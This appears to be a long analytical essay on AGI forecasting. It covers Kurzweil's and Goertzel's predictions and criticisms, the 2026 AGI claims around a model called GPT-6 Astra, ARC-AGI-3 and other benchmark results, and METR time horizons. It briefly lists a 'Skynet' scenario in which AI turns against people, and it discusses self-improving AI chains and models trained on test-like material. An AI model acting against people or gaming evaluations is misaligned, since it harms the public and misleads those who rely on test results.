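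Kurzweil's argument is weakest on timing. AI Impacts notes that he describes the growth of brain science as fast but never measures it in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. A scanner with twice the resolution produces more data, but not necessarily twice the understanding. Ordinary programming was improving too slowly to make up for a delay in brain science, so the forecast depended almost entirely on brain science advancing on schedule. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold between 2005 and 2029, while hardware that doubled every year would improve about 17-million-fold.

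The price of hardware matters less than Kurzweil's presentation suggests. A government or a large company could spend a billion dollars, rather than $1,000, on a computer to run the first human-level AI. That would buy a million times as much computing, equivalent to about 20 years of yearly doubling. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, twelve years before Kurzweil expected that much power for $1,000, but nobody had the software to make it think like a person.

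### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil derived the later date from total computing power. He estimated that 10 billion human brains, each doing 10^16 calculations per second, would total 10^26. He expected that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add 10^26 calculations per second, equal to his total for all living human brains.

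Kurzweil thought the change at that point would not yet be profound enough to count as the singularity, so he dated it to the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second. A trillion dollars' worth of machines would then do 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times as many as the human race.

AI Impacts reasonably asks why Kurzweil chose a billion times the power of all humanity as his threshold. If machines as powerful as all of humanity would not transform human life, it isn't clear why machines a billion times as powerful would, and a thousand or a million times might be enough. AI Impacts also notes a smaller mistake in how Kurzweil compares the machines built in one year with all existing brains, when he should count every machine in use. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

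The date also depends heavily on the doubling time continuing to shrink. An increase from 10^17 to 10^26 is a billion-fold, or about 30 doublings. Kurzweil allows roughly 14 years for it, so prices would have to halve every five or six months. If they kept halving once a year, as he said they were doing in 2005, the same calculation would put the singularity in the 2060s.

Kurzweil kept both dates in his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of the book, reports that he still expected the transformation by 2045. The Morning Star quotes his remark that babies born today will be "just graduating college" when it happens. He told The New York Times that year that people would merge with AI by 2045 and add vast computing power to their brains, according to Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*.

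Kurzweil has taken some satisfaction in keeping his forecast while others moved closer to it. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he recalled that the consensus at a 2006 conference was that human-level AI was 50 years away, while he said 23. At a later meeting, the consensus was 20 to 30 years, and he said 13.

But Kurzweil kept the same date while his original reason for it weakened. According to a list of his milestones in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025. Nobody had done that by then, or come close. By 2024 he could point to language models instead. Because of them, the forecast may well come true by 2029 or even earlier, but that would be for a different reason from the one he gave in 2005.

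### McDermott's objections and Goertzel's replies

McDermott's first objection was that Kurzweil offers no proof that a singularity is coming. Goertzel thought proof was the wrong thing to ask for. Proulx (2007), summarizing Goertzel's paper, reports his view that long-term prediction about AGI is very hard, and that the sensible approach is to describe several specific scenarios and ask how plausible each one is. By that standard, Kurzweil had done something useful by working out one plausible scenario in detail.

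This would be a good defence if Kurzweil's book had been more modest. Nobody can prove a claim about 2045, and economists and climate scientists make useful forecasts without proof. But Kurzweil did not present his scenario as one possibility among several. In the title of his 2006 talk, he said that we can "be confident" of AI able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. McDermott was entitled to ask what justified that confidence, and Goertzel, who also thought Kurzweil overconfident, did not really disagree with McDermott.

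McDermott's second objection was that we could copy a brain into a computer and still not understand human intelligence, just as someone can photocopy a page of Sanskrit without being able to read it.

Kurzweil's standard answer to this kind of complaint was weak. When a critic wrote that brain scanning had not yet greatly increased our knowledge of the brain, Kurzweil replied in a letter to Commentary that this was inconsistent with the quantity of data doubling every year. But the critic was talking about understanding, which doesn't necessarily grow with the quantity of data.

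Goertzel's reply is much better. He divides Kurzweil's route into four steps: scan human brains, build emulations from the scans, study the emulations, and use what we learn to create an AI that can improve itself. A working emulation would show that human-level intelligence can run on a computer, even if nobody understood how it worked. That understanding would come in the third step. An emulation would be far easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could record every neuron at once, stop the program, change one connection and run it again.

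So the objection fails against human-level AI, though it still has some force against what comes afterwards. Language models partly test the third step, because engineers can inspect every number inside one and rerun it as often as they like. They have learned some things this way, but after years of work they still can't explain most of what a large model does, so full access to a mind evidently doesn't guarantee that we will understand it quickly. But companies have made each generation of models much better than the last without that understanding, mainly by using more data and computing and by adjusting the training. So Goertzel's third step may be slower than he hoped and also less necessary.

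The reply also makes Kurzweil's hardware estimate of 10^16 harder to defend, because that estimate assumes that engineers know what each brain region does and can write something simpler that does the same job. If they copy the brain without understanding it, they have to reproduce the neurons in detail, which by Kurzweil's own reckoning takes 10^19. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2031 or 2032, eight or nine years after it buys 10^16.

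McDermott also considered the self-improvement step circular. An emulated brain would know no more about how intelligence works than the person it came from. Anyone who says it could redesign itself is assuming it has an understanding that the copying did not provide.

Goertzel answered McDermott by describing a chain of minds in which M1 builds a somewhat more intelligent mind, M2, which then builds M3, and so on. McDermott's objection seems to require a universal theory of intelligence that covers every mind in the chain, but M1 only has to know how to build M2 and need not understand M3. Tools developed in a similar way. The people who built the first metal lathes had no idea how to make a microchip, but they could make parts for better machines, which others used to make still better ones.

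He also compared the process with the scientific community. Scientists in 1700 had no general theory of how to make discoveries and could not have designed an electron microscope, but they left their successors better equipped than they had been. The comparison also suggests how the chain could start. One emulated neuroscientist would probably be no better at redesigning a mind than the original was, but a thousand copies working together and running faster than a brain might be.

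The charge of circularity therefore fails, because the chain shows that self-improvement is coherent, though not that it would get very far. Suppose M2 is 10% more capable than M1, M3 is 5% more capable than M2, and each later gain is half the one before. Every mind builds a better one and the chain never ends, but no mind is ever more than about 22% more capable than M1. Whether real gains would shrink like this, stay steady or grow is an empirical question that Goertzel's argument doesn't settle.

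McDermott last objected to Kurzweil's claim that machines would increase their abilities "without limit". McDermott was right if that means infinitely, but Kurzweil had already agreed. He wrote in the book's epilogue that the singularity does not reach infinite levels of anything, and he estimated the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. In the appendix, he also rejected equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a particular date, because matter and energy appear to be finite.

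A ceiling of 10^90 would not prevent superintelligence, because it is 10^64 times Kurzweil's figure for the entire human race. But it is a ceiling on calculation, not on ability. A chess program that examines a thousand times as many positions plays better, but far less than a thousand times better, and some problems, such as predicting next month's weather, may be unsolvable with any amount of computing. The reply therefore answers the objection about a "limit" but does not address McDermott's more interesting point that Kurzweil had given little reason to think ability would keep rising in step with computing power.

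### The missing confidence interval

Goertzel's own main criticism was that Kurzweil gave dates without confidence intervals, which here means a range of years with the probability that the event will fall within it. Proulx reports that Goertzel thought this mattered because people tend to be overconfident. Goertzel preferred the approach of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of the singularity and stressed how little anyone could know about what would follow it.

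The brain estimate alone gives some idea of how wide the interval should have been. (The arithmetic in the rest of this passage is neither Kurzweil's nor Goertzel's.) Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* counts connections to estimate the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations per second, the same as Kurzweil's main figure. It also extrapolates from the retina, which scientists understand relatively well. Each of the million or so fibres in the optic nerve carries the result of about 10,000 additions per second, so the retina does about 10^10. The brain is between 100 and 10,000 times as large, which gives 10^12 to 10^14.

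Even the top of that range is 100,000 times lower than the 10^19 that Kurzweil gave for a detailed simulation. A factor of 100,000 is about 16.6 doublings, so the date moves by about 17 years if price-performance doubles every year and about 33 if it doubles every two years. The other dates in the table are calculated from Kurzweil's assumption that $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2023.

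| Calculations per second needed | Year $1,000 buys them, doubling yearly | Year $1,000 buys them, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (retina, upper estimate) | 2016 | 2010 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil's main figure) | 2023 | 2023 |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil's detailed figure) | 2033 | 2043 |

Kurzweil allowed about six years between the hardware and a machine that passes the Turing test. With the same lag, yearly doubling gives a range of 2022 to 2039 instead of the single year 2029. This range is too narrow because it treats the six years as certain, though they had to cover all the brain science that nobody had yet done. It also leaves out the possibility that engineers never manage to copy a brain.

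### Goertzel's scenarios and the talking parrots

Goertzel also thought Kurzweil was wrong to treat copying the brain as though it were the only route to strong AI. This is a little unfair, since Kurzweil had said in his reply to Lanier that it was not. But his predicted dates depended on that route, and he did not work out any alternative in as much detail.

Goertzel's scenarios fall into three families. In the first, AI improves steadily, with no dramatic turning point. In the second, AGI research reaches a dead end. In the third, AGI leads to a singularity, and here he distinguishes several outcomes according to who or what ends up in charge:

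- In the Skynet scenario, which takes its name from the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, AI turns against people.
- In the Kurzweil scenario, people gradually merge with their machines.
- In the Sysop scenario, an AI runs our part of the universe rather as a system operator runs a computer network.
- The AI Big Brother scenario has a powerful AI watching over human society.
- A Singularity Steward would have the narrower job of guiding people safely through the transition.
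- Coherent Extrapolated Volition is a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer about it.

Some of these scenarios overlap. A Steward that never gave up its position, for example, would be hard to tell from Big Brother. The list is most useful as a corrective to Kurzweil, because it separates the question of whether AGI arrives at all from the question of what happens to people if it does, which he treated as one. Goertzel wanted teams of AI researchers, business leaders and others to develop such scenarios. But the scenarios are not forecasts, and he did not attach probabilities to them, so his treatment is no more precise than Kurzweil's about what to expect.

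He did have a favourite route to AGI, through computer games. He expected AI to learn faster in a virtual world than researchers could scan and emulate a whole brain. His example was a talking parrot in Second Life, a then-popular online world where people met and talked through animated figures. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits. It would learn the rules of language from the situations in which people used them, and its designers would build in motives to speak correctly.

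Thousands of people would teach the parrots, and what one parrot learned could help the others. Goertzel cited the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that many people's combined judgements can be better than an expert's. He also considered giving an AI the body of a virtual baby, which would explore its surroundings and ask questions in pursuit of its goals. It would lack the biases that a human baby inherits, but he hoped that having many teachers would compensate. As the systems became more intelligent, they would become part of people's social lives, which he thought might lead to the Big Brother or Steward scenario.

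A parrot is a clever choice, because people would enjoy teaching one and wouldn't expect much from it. Using Second Life also spared Goertzel the expense of robots. But he could not say how much the parrots would learn from such conversations. Someone first had to write a learning algorithm good enough to get from "hello" to human-level thought. Writing that algorithm was most of the problem, just as understanding the brain was most of the problem for Kurzweil.

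### How it turned out

Large language models, the systems that people now debate as possible AGI, learned mainly from text that people had written for one another. Engineers did not copy them from a brain, and they did not learn to talk by flying around a virtual world. Goertzel was right that brain emulation would not come first. By the end of 2024, the largest brain that scientists had mapped completely, connection by connection, was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many.

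Both men were partly right. Goertzel expected AI to learn language from very large numbers of people, and in a sense language models did, by training on text people had already written. Their later training on human ratings is much like teaching by correction. The models became useful without a body of any kind.

Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would matter enormously, because training language models takes more calculation than anybody could have afforded in 2005. In his letter to Commentary, he also described a team whose translation software did about as well as professional translators, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. The software had found the patterns itself, which is much closer to how language models work than anything in his account of brain scanning.

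In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), Goertzel explained why he doubted that Google was secretly building general AI. He wrote it after visiting the company and talking to its research director, Peter Norvig. He could see why people suspected it, since Google had money, computers, many employees with doctorates in AI, and founders who often talked about the subject. He was probably right about 2007, but ten years later Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models. They had developed it to improve machine translation, a narrow task.

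### The forecasters' records

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil had already made detailed predictions about what the world would be like in 2009. An organiser later divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Most volunteers graded only some of the statements, and together they made 531 judgements.

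| Verdict | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

Kurzweil was thus at least partly right about 43% of the time. That is better than it sounds, because many of the predictions were quite specific, and anyone making specific predictions ten years ahead should expect many to be wrong. The figure is also hard to put in context, since nobody asked another forecaster to predict the same things. A later assessment of the same kind found that his predictions for 2019 did considerably worse, with more than half clearly wrong.

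His own grading was much more generous. One assessment he commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct, and another found 127 of 147. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, complains that many of his predictions contain so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute. The gap between 43% and 94% tends to support that complaint. It also supports Goertzel's criticism, because a forecaster who believes he has been right nineteen times out of twenty has little reason to give a wide range of dates for his next prediction.

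Kurzweil predicted fairly well how cheaper and smaller computers would spread, a subject on which he had both data and professional experience. That record is weaker evidence for his 2029 forecast, because predicting when computing power will lead to human-level intelligence is a different kind of problem, and nobody had a run of earlier successes at it to learn from.

Goertzel has not always been more cautious than Kurzweil about dates. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", but said this would happen only "if we really, really try". It had not happened by 2016. The condition makes the forecast difficult to test, because he could reply that nobody tried hard enough, given how little money AGI research received at the time. In the 2007 paper he said only that AGI might be achievable within our lifetimes. In 2024, at a conference on AGI in Panama, he said that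 human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. This was the kind of range he had wanted from Kurzweil, although he didn't say how probable it was. It includes Kurzweil's date of 2029.

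## What tests show about the generality of current systems

In 2024, Kurzweil and Goertzel still placed human-level AI in the future, but in September 2026 two leading executives said that AGI had arrived or nearly had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither man defined AGI or named a test for it, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

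Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, which is partly a prediction about how people will use the word. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

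Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI", when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fortune reported that Huang added that the company need not stay that valuable. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he also said there was zero chance of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia. In September he credited the arrival of AGI to Astra, which did not exist as a product in March, so he had presumably changed his definition. He also has a commercial interest in the claim. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that he promised 400,000 more.

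Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He was right about the post, but other people have provided evidence about Astra, some of it impressive.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The most cited result came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of tests based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Brockman wrote on launch day that Astra had "saturated" the test, meaning Astra scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer measure improvement.

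ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and are not told how to win. They have to try the controls to learn what each one does, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, so having read a great deal should not help much. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level. The median excludes people who gave up, which makes the standard somewhat harder to beat.

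ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (software that connects a model to the test). With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so it can keep using earlier work. The scores below are for games that ARC Prize does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
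|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the gap comes almost entirely from memory. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Oddly, in the Standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which are kept, but that is only a guess.

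Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the better figure depends on the purpose. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The Next Web admits that it and many other outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% also came from the Standard harness. The correct comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

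The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago and would do much worse if she had to rely on a notebook after every move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which is reasonable but stricter than the condition the human players faced. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's description of the adapter gives little support to that explanation in this case, since the adapter is described as preserving the model's own work, not supplying hints about the games.

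Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels when run in the adapter at maximum effort, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer moves even after machines learned to finish the games. It found that the best models tend either to misunderstand a game altogether or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

Astra was not cost-efficient. Its best run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted. The cost of that run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

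The records of play also partly show how Astra solved the games. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and its next moves. When ARC Prize let it write and run programs, it built separate tools for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it wrote a program to find a path, then added others to fight, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so this was not a comparison with people. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result extraordinarily vindicating, but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

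ARC Prize called Astra's performance a "step-function change" but said that it was not claiming the model was AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal that a player can discover. Someone starting a new job can't rely on having consistent effects or a fixed goal. The result does show that Astra can learn some unfamiliar things quickly. Language models' supposed inability to do this was one of the most common reasons for denying that they were general, and that argument is now much weaker.

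### Research mathematics and office software

Other tests require more knowledge or more work. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions written by experts on many academic subjects. In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer much as a person would, by looking at the screen and using programs. AutomationBench tests whether a model can carry out a workflow with many steps. The AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

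These results would be very strange for a person. Hardly anyone can solve research problems across mathematics, while millions can fill in a form and copy the details into a spreadsheet. But scores on different tests can't be compared directly, because the designers of each test chose how hard to make it, so 41% on one can represent more ability than 98% on another.

Marcus explained the strength in mathematics in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, which he wrote in August before the model's release. He pointed out that a computer can generate mathematical problems and check the answers, so a company can produce unlimited reliable training material. The same is true of programming but not of military strategy, because nobody can test a plan repeatedly against a real enemy. He accused people who inferred general ability from Astra's mathematics of the fallacy of composition,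 which is assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

His explanation fits ARC-AGI-3 too, because the game signals a win. It fits office work less well, because Astra improved on its predecessor there even though success is often hard to check automatically. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40 minutes. So systems are also progressing in fields where success is hard to check, though progress there seems to be slower.

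A model's percentage score on long tasks also depends on whether the examiner gives credit for partly completed tasks. Suppose a model has to book a trip in ten steps and gets nine right, but enters the wrong date for the return flight. It scores 90% if the examiner gives partial credit and 0% if the examiner counts only completed tasks. A model that makes one such mistake in every task could get either score for the whole test. Two OSWorld figures are therefore comparable only if the examiners used the same scoring method.

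### Older tests and a bet

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Goertzel, the society's longtime chair, has spent much of his career on approaches to AGI that compete with OpenAI's. That gives him some reason to be unimpressed, but readers can check the comparison themselves.

Two of the oldest entries are Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it creates something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. For both, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models and no results for Astra. That evidence is indirect, but it is fairly good evidence about Astra's conversation, since a newer model is unlikely to have become much worse at it.

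Some other proposed tests would require more than a chat window. In the Robot Student Test, a machine must take university classes alongside people and earn a degree. Nilsson's Employment Test measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Astra has no body and could attempt this only by controlling a robot. In Morris and colleagues' view, AGI needn't do physical work, so this limitation would not count against Astra.

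The society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations that describe flowing fluids. An unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check. If the proof is correct, it would be strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra deserves credit only for the translation.

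Marcus prefers a test of his own. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage) sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. They left out physical tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks fall into three groups by the human ability they require.

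| Human ability required | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short, accurate biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
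| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide the result and may count a task as feasible even if no company has attempted it.

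A system that does everything in the first two groups scores only six points, so to reach eight it must also succeed at two of the tasks that very few people can do. No ordinary person would pass. Most Nobel laureates would fail too, because they are rarely also good at writing legal briefs and 10,000-line programs. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failing would be much weaker evidence that a system lacks it.

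In August, Marcus said he would be surprised if Astra managed five of the tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes him as writing on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. A few days later, Business Today reported him as saying that Astra met only one or two. These statements can be consistent, since he may have looked at Astra more closely after the launch, but they are all his informal judgements, and no panel has ruled on any of the tasks.

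The published evidence is most relevant to two of these tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of learning new games, though its games are much simpler than most commercial games. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to translating proofs, but a single proof from the company's own project isn't enough. Marcus and Brundage suggest testing this task on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20.

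### What a score leaves out

Even a perfect score on a well-designed test is limited evidence of generality, partly because the model may have trained on similar problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports record scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce the risk that a developer has tuned a model to the questions or that the answers were in its training text. But ARC Prize also publishes some of its games for anyone to play, and a developer could train a model on those and on thousands more invented in the same style.

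Such practice isn't dishonest, and people prepare for exams in the same way, but it changes what the score means. A high score suggests a broad ability to learn if the model has practised little, but after a lot of practice it may mean only that the model is good at this kind of game. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true of Astra, because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

The tasks can also be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, for several years a standard programming test, models try to fix real software bugs and are scored by automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems in training. The faulty checks could lower a model's score and the earlier exposure could raise it, but not necessarily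 by the same amount.

A more basic problem is that the systems' skills are uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues called the abilities of the models they tested in 2025 "jagged", and testing what a model does well, however often, won't reveal what it does badly. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This was a prediction, though he may well be right. He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test of AGI.

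Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further, telling Information Age that a high score shows only that a system does well on that benchmark, and that no definition is stable enough to judge the larger claim against. This seems too strict, since good results on many different exams are evidence of a student's wide ability even though exams never test everything the student knows. Her objection is stronger against Brockman's use of one test than against the whole collection of results.

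Most of the tests also provide little evidence about learning over a long period. A language model's network does not normally change after training. The model can learn the rules of a game during a session because the text it receives includes the earlier moves or its notes on them. That text is lost when the session ends unless a program saves it.

Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need to learn continuously or could write things down instead. Brockman replied that the important thing was whether the system could learn from its user and adapt, and that whether its memory was in the network or in a written "scratchpad" was a detail. He thought scratchpads had already gone "unreasonably far".

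ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence on this, but it is mixed. With notes alone, Astra scored 62.7%, far above any earlier model in the same conditions, which supports Brockman. But keeping the reasoning as well raised the score by more than 35 points, so much of what the model had worked out never reached the notes. A surgeon couldn't pass on her skill to someone who had never operated by leaving a notebook, however thorough. Nobody knows yet whether saved text can replace months of practice for a machine, and these games end within hours, too soon to show it.

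### Whether the bar keeps moving

Some people dismiss all these reservations because, they say, critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The complaint has some historical basis. Musser notes that researchers used to revise their view of what separates people from machines after each advance, such as the programs that won at chess and Go. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote months before Astra that generality "has been achieved". His reason was the breadth of what language models can do, which is close to the reason Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave in 2023.

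*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. It points out that Marcus helped develop a ten-domain definition of AGI but used the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence, to argue against Huang. Forrester also thought Huang's claim sounded like marketing.

Forrester is right about the tasks, since a machine that can write prize-winning novels and make Nobel-quality discoveries is well beyond the "well-educated adult" of the ten-domain definition. But Marcus was choosing the higher of two standards he had already endorsed. He did not raise the standard in response to Astra, because he and Brundage had set the tasks 20 months earlier. The lower standard might not have helped Huang either, since GPT-5's long-term memory had fallen far short of it.

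Researchers have lowered the standard for AGI as well as raised it. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term first covered anything a person could do, including fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, many researchers limited it to tasks at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI on the strength of benchmarks also lower the standard, because the idea had always centred on flexibility in the real world.

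ARC Prize has the best answer so far to the charge that the standard for AGI keeps changing. It replaces its tests as machines master them, but it still defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each test uses tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. If nobody could find any more such tasks, the gap between people and machines would have closed. By this standard, Astra has removed one important example, but how many remain is an open question.

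The next ARC test may be harder to defend as a measure of generality. ARC Prize says it is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI makes the next improvement. Ordinary people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but most have never invented anything important, and none has redesigned a brain. If the next version requires either ability, a machine could fail it and still do everything that most people can.

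## What observed work shows about current systems

Much of people's mental work is paid, so watching AI systems do some of that paid work provides evidence that puzzles can't. Researchers have timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then given AI models the same tasks. They have also measured what happened when companies and freelance clients used the models. The timed tasks suggest much faster progress than the results from companies and clients do. One possible reason is that the systems are less general than they look.

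### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

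METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it is a two-hour task. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

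P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which P(t) is 0.8.

A 50% success rate is an average, and the rate can differ widely from task to task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

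| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

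The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. They are less exact than they look. On the earlier set, GPT-5 had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

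The 80% horizons are much shorter. Before the correction, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon. A curve through those two points would put its 99% horizon at about nine seconds. That estimate is too unreliable to take literally, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few faulty tasks could change them greatly. But the 12-hour figure is still a poor basis for planning for an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time.

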